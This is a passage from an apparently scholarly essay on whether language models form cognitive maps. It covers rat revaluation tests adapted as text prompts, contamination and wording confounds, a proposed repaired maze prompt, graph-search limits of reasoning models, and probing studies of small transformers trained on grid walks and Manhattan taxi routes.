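| Animals, listed in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals, listed in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Unrelated words, learned from feedback alone | 40% |

GPT-4o learned the individual pairs within three to five trials but scored roughly at chance on the new pairs. Rane and colleagues conclude that it had no general ability to make transitive inferences. However, the feedback version also removed the words that express an order, such as "bigger than", so GPT-4o may have been able to make the inference but not recognised that the task required it. Either way, a model's score on a described maze is a poor guide to how it would do in a maze it had to learn from feedback.

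### Rereading the past

The revaluation tests can distinguish the three learners because each chooses using only what it has stored, whereas a language model still has the whole description in its prompt when it chooses.

Suppose a model first reads about the six-room maze and works out only that room 2 is better than room 1. When the doors change, it can still follow the sentences in the prompt from room 1 to the 50 dollars. It passes the transition test, although it would have failed if it had relied only on what it worked out earlier.

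The reward test takes the same number of lookups, so a subject that rereads the prompt should find the two tests about equally hard, whatever it has stored. GPT-4's similar scores on them in CogEval are as consistent with rereading as with model-based learning.

Failures also become ambiguous. After the doors change, the text contains two statements about where room 3 leads. A model that uses the older one will choose room 2, as a successor learner would, even if it has nothing like a table of expected visits. This ambiguity is the most serious fault of the text versions because better wording cannot remove it.

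### The first choice

A rat makes its first choice after a change without any new practice. A model that writes a chain of thought can trace the path behind each door to its end before it answers, which amounts to a practice run of each.

Forbidding the reasoning causes a different problem. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) count limited computation as an "auxiliary factor", a cause of failure that is not part of the ability under test. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally but solve it at once with pen and paper. Similarly, theoretical work they cite shows that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer directly. They also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation as many times as the researcher chooses. On one sentence with a missing word, it favoured the wrong word after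 a few repetitions and the right one after more, although the model itself had not changed.

A model that answers without reasoning may get the answer wrong because it had too little computation. If it is allowed to reason, it may get the answer right by trying out both routes. Researchers can report scores for both conditions, but neither score is equivalent to a rat's first turn.

CogEval's follow-up questions came in the same conversation as the original question, so the model's first answer, "room 2", was part of the text and may have made the model more likely to repeat it. Using new conversations avoids this problem and gives the researcher an unlimited supply of subjects with no memory of earlier tests, which is an advantage over using rats.

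### Wanting the food

The latent learning experiments depended on making rats hungry or thirsty at the right moment, whereas a language model is only told to make the most money. An instruction is a reasonable choice for a chatbot, because a fair comparison gives each subject a goal that it will act on. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that researchers reward rodents with water, children with stickers and adults with money, and that paying rodents in dollars would test something different.

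The timing of the goal matters more, because latent learning has to happen before the goal appears. If a prompt opens with the instruction to find the most money, the model can use that goal to process every later sentence about the maze. CogEval's prompts are better because they put the question at the end, though they mention the money earlier.

A model can also misunderstand its instructions, especially when they are as ambiguous as CogEval's ordinary shortcut prompt. This problem is unlikely with a hungry rat, because food motivates it without instructions.

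### Whether the model has read about the experiment

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test or its answers. Momennejad and colleagues argue that there is little or no chance of this with CogEval. The human experiments used pictures or videos, and as far as they know, nobody had turned them into text before. They also avoided published planning tests that might already be in the training data. Finally, they gave GPT-4 a reference to a particular figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map, which it could not do.

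For the models of 2023, this is a good defence against memorised answers. GPT-4's failure to draw the map adds little to that defence, because a model can store information and still fail to produce it when given an unfamiliar cue, as the studies of reversed facts showed. Rewording a problem also doesn't make it a new kind of problem. The participants saw pictures, but the papers about them describe the mazes and the correct choices in words.

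How much a model's experience with similar puzzles matters depends on the claim. If the model finds the best route through an unpublished maze, that experience is no more cheating than the practice that made Harlow's monkeys faster at solving new problems. But it does count against the claim that planning emerged without any training in it.

The defence no longer holds for newer models, whose training data may include CogEval's prompts. The prompts have been public since September 2023, and anyone can work out the answers. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, advises against using well-known test items even with small changes, since a model may link the altered item to the original. She also notes that researchers cannot check the training data of closed models, which include most of the models in CogEval.

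Her main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of everyday knowledge. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it's too small, and the model has to say what is too small. By 2020, language models scored over 90%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues then removed the first half of each sentence, or the names of the two objects, so that nobody could work out the answer. The models still scored above chance, which meant that some of their success came from word associations. A researcher could run the same check on a maze by deleting the doors from the prompt. If the model still picks the right room more often than chance, it is using something other than the maze's layout.

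### Clues in the wording

Removing one clue to the right answer often introduces another. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment on whether macaques can judge how many shapes are in a picture. More shapes usually cover more area, so the experimenters kept the total area constant. But then the individual shapes got smaller as their number grew, which was a new clue. They eventually used seven sets of pictures, each ruling out a different way to succeed without judging number.

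Room numbers are a similar case, because they form an odd-even pattern in the six-room maze. Replacing them with names removes that pattern, but "kitchen" and "dining room" would suggest that those rooms are connected. GPT-4o's lower score on animals in reverse order shows how outside knowledge can interfere with what a prompt states. Random strings avoid such associations but may be harder to process, because a model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Common, unrelated words are probably the best compromise.

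CogEval's transition prompt also describes a door that "suddenly" leads somewhere else, and that word signals that the change is important. Asking the same question twice gives further reason to guess that the answer has changed.

### A revaluation prompt with fewer faults

The following version of the transition test keeps the shape of the six-room maze and repairs what wording can repair.

> Each room in a building has a name, and each door works in one direction only. Staff sometimes move doors or coins overnight. On Monday, Candle leads to Ribbon. Saddle leads to Lemon and to Anchor. Pepper has no exit and holds 10 coins. Lemon leads to Violin. Ribbon has no exit and holds 50 coins. Violin leads to Pepper. Anchor leads to Candle. On Tuesday you start in Violin, and its only door leads to Ribbon. Then you start in Candle, and its only door leads to Pepper. Everything else is as it was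 on Monday. You are now in Saddle, and all the coins are back in place. You want to reach as many coins as possible. Which room do you enter first? Answer with one name.

The answer is Lemon, which now leads through Violin to the 50 coins in Ribbon. The names have no natural order, and the Monday list does not give either path from start to finish. The goal comes last, and the model has not already given an answer.

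Each prompt needs a control prompt in which Tuesday's doors lead where they did on Monday, so the answer is still Anchor. A model should get credit only if it answers both prompts correctly. Random guessing would then succeed 25% of the time, and a model that always switched doors, or never did, would score zero. For a matching reward test, researchers would keep the doors the same and swap the two amounts of coins. They would generate hundreds of versions of each test with new names and sentence orders, vary which door is better, and run each version with and without written reasoning.

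People should take the test as well. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people items from nine published tests for AI. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. Most of those tests require judgements about matters such as humour or morality, so agreement should be higher for a maze. But people's answers would still quickly reveal a question with two correct answers, such as the shortcut prompt.

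Several faults remain. The model still reads about the maze instead of learning it by moving around, so it has no strong habit to overcome. It has probably encountered similar puzzles. The most serious fault is that Monday's list is still in the prompt when the model chooses. Researchers could have the model write a note, then delete the list before reporting Tuesday's changes, much as CheeseBench limits what a model can carry forward. But the list is only about 210 characters long, so the model could copy it into its note. Preventing this would require a maze whose description is much longer than the note, and the test would then depend partly on how well the model takes notes.

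### Denying an ability and granting it too easily

Researchers who study animal minds have sometimes denied animals abilities they have (under-attribution) and sometimes credited them with abilities they lack (over-attribution). Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that AI researchers should learn from both mistakes. In one case of under-attribution, dogs failed to find a reward that an experimenter had carried in a container and left out of sight, and early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted them. The standard example of over-attribution is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues.

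Firestone describes under-attribution as confusing performance (what a subject does) with competence (what it knows). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. The remedy is to remove the irrelevant obstacle and test again, which can also confirm a failure. Researchers who thought chimpanzees might lack only the vocal tract for speech taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more plausible that the ability itself was missing.

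Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such obstacles matter for 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the models either wrote the answer to a puzzle or only had to give the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives. In another, they either said which of two sentences was more grammatical or only had to give the grammatical one a higher probability. The models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap was significantly larger for smaller models in three of the four areas tested. One model's abilities also appeared earlier in training when the test was less demanding.

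Guessing may explain part of the gap in the puzzles. A model that is guessing will sometimes favour the right option from a short list, but it will almost never write the right answer. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because chance is 50% either way, but the effect of size there was only just significant. For the repaired maze prompt, Hu and Frank's approach would compare the probabilities of "Lemon" and "Anchor" directly. This would be especially useful for small models such as Alpaca, whose low scores in CogEval may partly reflect trouble with the format.

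An ability can also stay hidden because something else in the network interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf describe small transformers that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept making mistakes on new problems until they lost the answers they had memorised earlier.

It isn't always clear which demands are irrelevant. Language models can solve puzzles about sequences of letters, but they do worse when the researcher shuffles the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly. CogEval has the same problem with long routes, because Momennejad and colleagues use the same prompts to test whether GPT-4 has a map and whether it can plan. A long search is an irrelevant demand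 in a test for a map, so the researcher should make it easier, but searching is the ability that a test of planning should measure.

Fixing one error can also cause the other. In a study of complicated sentences, people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. That correction was fair, but in a revaluation test a solved example shows the model how to respond to a change, which is the choice the subject is not supposed to have practised.

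To guard against over-attribution, Rane and colleagues recommend that experimenters use control conditions to try to disprove their own explanation. In one study, chimpanzees picked the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about particular pictures instead of a general rule about matching. Ivanova suggests using many tests that differ in form, because a single shortcut is unlikely to work on all of them.

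### Morgan's canon and human-centred bias

The traditional safeguard against over-attribution is Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the nineteenth century. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would be enough. Rane and colleagues recommend it for language models. Scholars disagree about how strict it is. Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that readers have often mistaken it for a ban on mental explanations wherever a behaviourist one is available.

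The canon is also hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear which processes count as lower. For a rat, a habit built up over many runs is simpler than a map. A model can't acquire a habit that way during the test, because its weights don't change. Looking up a sentence about a door, however, is among the easiest things it can do. The simple explanation to rule out is therefore that the model answered by rereading the prompt.

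Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, accepts the canon as a corrective but warns about the opposite bias. Someone who assumed that only animals that navigate by sight can have cognitive maps would overlook bats and dolphins, which might build theirs from echoes. Buckner especially criticizes anthropofabulation, his term for comparisons with an exaggerated idea of human ability. In some studies, for example, children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger through a plastic screen, and researchers treated the difference in scores as a difference between species. Buckner deliberately leaves language out of his discussion, but the warning applies to GPT-4's failures on CogEval's clustered graphs, since the study had no human scores for the same prompts.

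Millière and Rathkopf describe another bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism: the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. A network that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no human would use that method, but one that has only memorised a huge table of sums cannot, because the table doesn't help with a new sum.

They consider the objection that people are the right standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking but should not be part of the definition. If an ability required a brain by definition, no experiment could show that a computer had it, and the question would no longer be empirical.

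### Defining a map by what it does

Momennejad and colleagues take a similar position. They define abilities by function, so different kinds of system can have the same ability, and they say they do not require models to be human-like. This answers the objection that transformers are too different from rats. The definition also suits planning well, because a model that reliably found the best route through new mazes would be able to plan, whether it used a map, a search or a method that no animal has.

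The defence is weaker for cognitive maps, which the same paper defines as representations of a task's structure. A model that has built such a representation and one that looks up each door as needed could give the same answers to every prompt. The two still differ in what they represent, so saying that the second has no map is not a prejudice against unfamiliar methods.

Momennejad and colleagues do not keep to a purely functional view either. They suggested that the models succeeded on small graphs by using memorised routes, which is a claim about how the models got the answer. They could reply that the ability they mean covers graphs of every kind, so failures on clustered graphs count against it even by a functional standard. That reply is fair for planning, but it leaves open whether the models had a map.

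Rane and colleagues recommend a convention from animal research that would make such claims clearer. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and less of it as the pups get older. Biologists call this "functional teaching" because it has the effects of teaching, whether or not the adults know what their pups know. Similarly, researchers could say that a model that passes the repaired prompt and its partner shows functional revaluation, and leave open whether it stored the building or reread Monday's list.

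## Telling a map from a search through the prompt

A model that has stored a building's layout and a model that rereads the building's description may give the same answers, but they reach them differently and should fail on different questions. The six-room maze is too small to reveal the difference because it offers only one choice, while a community graph offers one in every room.

### Four ways to find one route

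Imagine a building with twelve rooms in three wings, A, B and C. In wing A, doors join every pair of rooms except A1 and A4, which are at opposite ends. The other two wings have the same plan. Three more doors join the wings in a ring, from A4 to B1, from B4 to C1 and from C4 to A1. All 18 doors work in both directions, and every room has three of them. (A real test would use arbitrary names, since these labels give the layout away.)

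The task is to get from A2 to B4 in as few moves as possible. The shortest route takes four moves, for example through A4, B1 and B2. Going the other way round, through wing C, takes five.

A model can copy the route if the prompt states it, perhaps as a record of someone's walk. The model finds the current room in the record and writes the next one, so four lookups are enough. It can also copy the answer to a question about part of the walk, such as how to get from A4 to B2, but it can't copy a route that the prompt leaves out.

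In a written search, the model follows the stated doors in its chain of thought. With breadth-first search, it checks one room at a time, looking up that room's three doors and noting any new rooms. Starting from A2, it checks nine rooms and makes 27 lookups before it finds B4. Depth-first search finds a longer route if the model always takes the lowest-numbered new room in its current wing first. It then reaches B4 in seven moves, going through A1, A3, A4, B1, B2 and B3.

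A model can also search within its layers, without writing anything. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that in small transformers trained on graphs, the vector for each place holds the set of places reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets for every place at once, so the reach can double with each layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) moves ahead. Four layers can look three moves ahead and five layers can look five, so five are enough to find B4 from A2.

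The last way is to read the route from coordinates. Suppose the model has given each room a position on a ring. A1 is at 0, A2 and A3 are both at 1, A4 is at 2, B1 is at 3, and so on round to C4 at 8, next to A1 again. In this building, the shorter distance round the ring between two rooms equals the number of moves between them, except that the two middle rooms of each wing share a position but are one move apart. B4 is at 5, so the model can calculate directly that it is four moves from A2. To find the route, the model repeatedly moves to the neighbour closest to 5, which takes 12 comparisons in total.

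Now suppose the door between A4 and B1 closes, which makes the five-move route through wing C the shortest.

| Strategy | Work to get from A2 to B4 | After the door closes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4 lookups | Repeats the blocked route |
| Written search | 9 rooms opened | Finds the new route, opening 8 rooms |
| Internal search | 5 layers | Finds the new route with the same 5 layers |
| Coordinates | 12 comparisons | Goes back and forth between A4 and its neighbours |

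Closing the door makes the route longer, but the written search opens one fewer room because the door cuts off rooms it would have explored. The work the search requires depends on how much of the building it explores, and only indirectly on distance.

The coordinate strategy fails because A4 still looks like the way to B4. Updating a graph map only requires removing one link. But closing that door changes the shortest distance between 17 of the 66 pairs of rooms. A4 and B1, for example, go from one move apart to eight. A model that stores positions would have to change many of them.

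### Signs that could separate them

The four strategies should respond differently when researchers vary the question.

| Change to the test | Copying | Written search | Internal search | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is further away | Little effect | Longer reasoning, more errors | Sudden failure beyond some depth | Errors mainly where two routes are nearly equal |
| The model may not write out its reasoning | Works | Fails | Works up to that depth | Works |
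| One link disappears | Fails | Adapts | Adapts | Fails until the positions change |
| The question asks for a direction | Fails | Can add up stated directions | Can add up a few | Answers at once |

A model may also mix strategies, for instance by using rough positions to decide which room to open next, so no single row is decisive.

The best evidence on distance comes from orderings instead of mazes. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared questions about orders that models had learned in training, such as countries by population, with questions about invented orders. The prompt gave the invented orders as separate statements, such as "Leo is taller than Max". Someone who steps through the statements should do worse when more of them separate the two names, while someone who already knows the whole order should do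 better, because items far apart in it are easier to distinguish.

In 15 of 18 language models that answered directly, accuracy rose with distance for the learned orders and fell with distance for the invented ones. When the models could reason, nearly all needed more text to compare distant pairs from the invented orders. Forty people showed the same reversal in accuracy, and distance slowed them only when the order was new.

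Causal interventions on one of the models, Qwen3-32B, suggest that it uses two separate mechanisms. When Russin and colleagues erased the part of its internal activity that encoded an item's rank, it did worse on the learned orders, but its step-by-step answers did not get worse. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads had roughly the opposite effect. A maze study would need this kind of evidence, though an ordering is simpler than a maze because it never branches.

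For routes, position-based strategies have a different weakness. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten places, and one reached 99.4% accuracy. The models seemed to give each link a position, with similar positions for links close together in the graph, and to pick the next step by its closeness to the goal. The researchers found no sign of a conventional search. Errors tended to occur where other paths were almost as short as the best one, as with the four-move and five-move routes from A2 to B4. Longer paths were not necessarily harder. The prompts contained no distances or directions, so a model can evidently construct coordinates from links alone.

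### Where written search breaks down

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far written search can go. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96% on an older set of graph problems, but those problems required looking fewer than two steps ahead on average. On new graphs that required up to 800 steps, accuracy fell to zero or close to it, typically between 100 and 200 steps, and earlier when there were more branches. These models are from early 2025, so the exact limits are probably out of date.

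The errors were what one would expect from a model that searches a list. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 attempts on hard graphs where DeepSeek-R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15, it overlooked a link stated in the prompt, and in five it missed an exit from the starting point. It then usually searched the wrong branch correctly.

Reasoning length was a less reliable sign. It should grow with distance, but the models wrote less on the hardest graphs, even though they rarely ran out of space. Researchers should therefore measure length only where the model still succeeds.

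The order of the sentences strongly affected the results. The models failed on long enough chains, even those with no branches, but all of them were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the places in the order of the route, presumably because they could copy. Shuffling the sentences is therefore an easy way to test for copying, since it should affect a model much less if the model has already put the links together.

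### Answering without written reasoning

A model that is not allowed to write a chain of thought may still search internally. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how deep such a search can go. Its graphs had a central place with several equally long branches, and the model had to name the first step towards the end of one branch. The six-room maze has this shape, with two branches of three rooms.

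GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, did better than chance at up to five steps, or seven when the prompt included solved examples. So a correct answer about the six-room maze, given without written reasoning, is weak evidence that the model had a map before it read the question.

Training did not extend this range much. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could learn to solve problems of up to five steps, and the best models could then solve problems of up to eight. When trained directly on problems of six or more steps, they performed at chance. When models learned to write out the path backwards from the goal, they solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates. These branches never divide, so the model can trace them back one link at a time. In the twelve-room building, it would have to keep track of alternatives, so the limit might be lower.

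A sharp drop in accuracy beyond a certain distance can be a sign of internal search. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested whether a transformer with an adjustable number of internal steps could tell if one place was reachable from another. For distances of up to eight links, it was always right when it had at least as many steps as there were links. With one step too few, its accuracy fell to chance. A model like this with four internal steps could tell that B4 was reachable from A2, but not after the closed door made the route five moves long. Ma and Sojoudi's five-layer transformer would not show this drop, because five layers are enough for both routes.

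### Consistent mistakes and unseen directions

If a model has a map, its mistakes should be consistent with one another. Suppose it uses coordinates and has put C1 at position 7 instead of 6. It will then give the distance from C1 to B4 as two moves instead of one, and the distance from C1 to C4 as one move instead of two. Researchers could ask for all 66 distances in separate conversations and check whether a single set of twelve positions reproduces the answers, including the wrong ones. A false link in a graph map would also cause consistent errors, because it would shorten every route that could use it. A model that searches the text afresh each time is less likely to repeat a mistake, unless one of the sentences is hard to read.

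Questions about direction are the most demanding. The description of the building contains no compass directions, so researchers would have to add some, such as "B1 is ten metres east of A4". They could then ask which way C2 lies from A2. A model with a chain of thought could add up the directions along a path, so the question is a better test of whether the model has a map if it has to answer immediately.

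Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, ran a similar test on information stored in a model's weights. They placed 1,024 sites on an artificial map 100 kilometres square and trained a small Qwen model on sentences that gave the distance and direction between pairs of sites. For pairs left out of training, the average error was 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for direction. A second, small network estimated each site's position from the model's internal activity with an average error of 1.2 kilometres.

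The sites were familiar, because training had included 80% of the pairs. But the errors were still only 2.6% and 5.4% when training included 40% of the pairs. This is good evidence of a coordinate map, and the prompt contained no description to search.

Xia and colleagues then trained the model on routes along the roads. It gave the exact shortest route between two sites 84% of the time if it had seen routes from those sites to other places. If it had seen no routes involving them, it never gave the exact route. Its routes still ran in roughly the right direction, so it had learned where the sites were but not which roads led there.

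Something similar may be true of people. *GPSBench* (2026) cites a 1982 study in which people who explored a place mainly learned its routes, while people who studied a map of it learned its layout. A test of direction and a test of routes can therefore give different results for the same subject, so one cannot replace the other.

### What a planning benchmark measures

A planning benchmark gives the model all the rules, the starting situation and the goal, then scores its plan. For the twelve-room building, it would list the 18 doors and ask for a route from A2 to B4. A model that searched the list correctly and retained nothing would rightly get full marks. A map test would remove the list before asking about a route, a closed door or a direction that the model had no reason to prepare for. The map test measures what the model has retained and whether it can use that knowledge to answer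 a new question.

Search alone can do well on planning benchmarks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models and conventional planners 360 new tasks, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods. The best conventional planner, which searches through possible actions, solved 234. It starts each task from nothing, so nobody would say it had a cognitive map of the blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and some of the models' plans ran to more than 200 steps.

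When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks but wrote much more reasoning. GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205. The models therefore got some help from the meanings of words, though the best one could manage without it. In the block tasks, Gemini often did not search. It put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which gives a valid plan without comparing alternatives.

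PlanBench, an older benchmark, now leaves little room for improvement. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the tasks in four PlanBench sets without special help.

A model can even have another program do the search. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) tested a language model on finding the length of the shortest path between two places in graphs of 50 places. When the model could write code to process the graph, it was right at every distance. Writing code is a sensible way to solve the problem, but the result doesn't show whether the model had stored the graph.

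### A search tree called a cognitive map

The distinction is harder to apply when a model writes down its own representation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, trained a model to solve grid mazes by writing what they call a cognitive map. The prompt gives the size of the grid, the start, the goal and the position of every obstacle. The model builds a tree by listing the possible moves from each cell and working out where each one leads, until it connects the start to the goal. It then traces the path back through the tree and writes the plan.

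A model trained with the best version of the method on grids of up to 10×10 cells found the optimal route in 76.5% of tests on grids of up to 20×20. A model that wrote only the plan did so in 19.0% of tests, and one that first wrote an ordinary chain of thought did so in 26.5%.

Kim and colleagues treat success on larger grids as a proxy for having a cognitive map, but a general search procedure should also work on larger grids. Their comparison supports this. A model they trained to explore by depth-first search reached the goal in 94.5% of tests, compared with 88.5% for the best "cognitive map" model, when both could move through the grid step by step. Both models were searching, but the "cognitive map" model planned before moving and could rule out dead ends in writing. The explorer had to walk into them, so it took many more steps.

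The label has some merit because the model made the tree, and the tree, like a graph map, is an explicit record of how places connect. But its fit also depends on whether the tree can be used to answer questions other than the one that produced it.

In the twelve-room building, it would do so badly. The breadth-first search from A2 to B4 finds all twelve rooms, but its tree contains only the 11 doors through which it first found them. Someone with only this tree would take eight moves to get from C1 to B4, even though a door joins them. If the door between A4 and B1 closed, the tree would contain no route to wing B. Even a full record of the search would miss the door between C1 and B4, because the search ends before it opens either room.

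This weakness could not appear in Kim's grids because each had exactly one valid path from start to goal, which ruled out shortcuts and detours. A fairer test would use mazes with loops and change the goal after deleting the maze's description but keeping the tree. Until the model finds good routes in such a test, "written search" describes the tree better than "map".

### Whether a map is more than a graph and a search

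Kim and colleagues could reply that a cognitive map is only a graph and a way of searching it. Stored links don't produce a route until some process joins them. Tolman and Honzik's rats needed only stored links and a way to combine them to see that one block had closed two paths. If the rats were using a map, a language model that combines stored links should count as using one too.

Evidence from humans supports this reply. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people solving mazes traced possible paths with their eyes before choosing, sometimes following one path far ahead and sometimes comparing several. In Russin's experiments, when the order was new, people took longer over pairs that were farther apart in it, as expected if they were searching step by step.

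The evidence from other animals is weaker. Pigeons, rats and monkeys can all make transitive inferences about rankings, but Russin and colleagues know of no animal other than humans that does worse as the distance between two items in the ranking grows. The lack of such a decline suggests that these animals use a stored order instead of a chain of steps, although this may not apply to routes.

The reply is right that searching is no evidence against a map. But it matters where the links between places are when the search begins, because a rat has to remember them and a model can look them up in its prompt. A model's search is evidence for a map if it still works after researchers have removed the description and any copy of it.

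A defender could also argue that the model has, in one sense, already stored every door, because attention draws on vectors the model computed when it read the prompt. By that standard, any model that can read the prompt has a graph map, as would a person who had memorized the 18 sentences. The standard is consistent, but it makes the test too easy to be of much interest.

A more useful question is whether the model has combined the links before anyone asks about a route. Russin's results suggest that it often has not. The models read every statement before the question, so they could have worked out the whole order in advance. If they had, distant pairs should have been easier, but for most models they were harder.

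## Small transformers trained on walks and routes

An experimenter can control everything a laboratory rat learns about a maze before the test, but nobody has that control over a commercial language model, whose training text may include almost anything. Researchers can regain control by training a small transformer from scratch only on walks or routes, and then examining its internal activity for a map. They have mostly wanted to know whether a model learns more about a place from wandering walks or from the best routes to a goal.

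### Learning a grid by wandering or by planning

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three small GPT-2 models, each with 124 million parameters, on walks through four-by-four grids of rooms. Every room had an arbitrary two-letter name, and a walk looked like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh". A step north from gh leads back to ab, but a model can only predict this by working out that the moves make a square. The names changed from grid to grid, so the models could not memorise a layout in their weights and had to learn to work out new layouts in context.

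The random-walk model learned to predict each next step in 120-step walks. The route model read a tour that visited all 16 rooms exactly once, then had to write a shortest path between two of them. The hybrid model started as a copy of the route model and was then trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of the tours.

On five-by-five grids, which were larger than any in training, the random-walk model gave a correct next step 98.3% of the time. The route model solved every problem of the type used in its training, but only 3.6% of those that required crossing the larger grid from one edge to the other. The two scores measure different things, because any legal move counted as correct for the random-walk model. A direction picked at random on a five-by-five grid is legal about 80% of the time, though the model also had to name the room it would reach. The route model had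 to write a whole path with no wasted moves, including four moves in a row in one direction, which the smaller training grids had no room for.

The hybrid is a fairer comparison because it did the same task as the route model. It solved 78% of the edge-to-edge problems, but only 28.6% of problems with a start and goal further apart than any pair in training.

The random-walk model did not always use a map either. After two or three steps it was right every time, apparently because it favoured going back the way it had come, which is always legal. Its accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps but rose above 96% after 30, by which time it no longer favoured going back.

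### Removing the directions

Baumgartner and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity, to find out what information the models had stored. In the random-walk model, the probe's estimates of each room's coordinates were poor at layer 1 (an R² of 0.15, where 1 is perfect) and good by layer 8 of 12 (0.93). The two coordinate axes were almost at right angles in the model's activity.

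A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also tested what the model needed. They set its vectors for all the earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer, then had it complete loops of 4 to 12 moves. Accuracy was close to zero when they did this at an early layer and 100% from layer 8 onwards.

In the example above, the model can combine EAST and SOUTH into a position for ef, one room east and one south of ab. Once the vector for ef contains that position, the model no longer needs the direction words. The removal test shows that the random-walk model had made a change of this kind by layer 8, and the probe shows that the rooms' vectors contained coordinates at that layer. Together, these results are good evidence for a coordinate map.

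The route model and the hybrid recovered only gradually as the removal moved to later layers, and both depended somewhat on the direction words throughout. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models track a path by adding up the moves each time instead of storing where the rooms are.

This contrast is less secure than the result for the random-walk model, because the removal test used different tasks. The random-walk model had to close a loop, while the other two had to write a shortest path. Tracking a path is also a normal way to build a map. *MapFormer* (2025) describes a transformer that learns maps by path integration, which lets it recognise that going up, right, right and down has the same result as going right twice. The random-walk model must also have added up moves, in its first seven layers, so the difference between the models is whether they stored the result.

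These results come from experiments with 16 rooms and a small model. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for larger environments or models, and that they did not explain the mechanism behind the route models' failure.

### Taxi routes and forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a much larger map, of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They generated directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths through a map with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

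All three models seemed excellent. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones that still allowed it to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid when the replacement turns were random.

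| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path examples averaged about 38 moves, so a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn would affect about a third of routes. Roughly the same share failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

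Unlike tests of legal turns, forced detours put the subject where its usual route no longer works, as Tolman and Honzik's block did. They also produce sequences of turns that are absent from the training data of a model trained on shortest paths, since none of its examples contains a wrong turn. A model could therefore have a good street map and still fail because it cannot compute its location from an unfamiliar series of turns.

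Vafa and colleagues also explain why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They instead compare longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible after both. On this compression test, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk model 0.50. If two routes end in different places, some directions should be possible after one and not the other. The random-walk model reproduced nearly all of these differences, and the shortest-path model only 20%.

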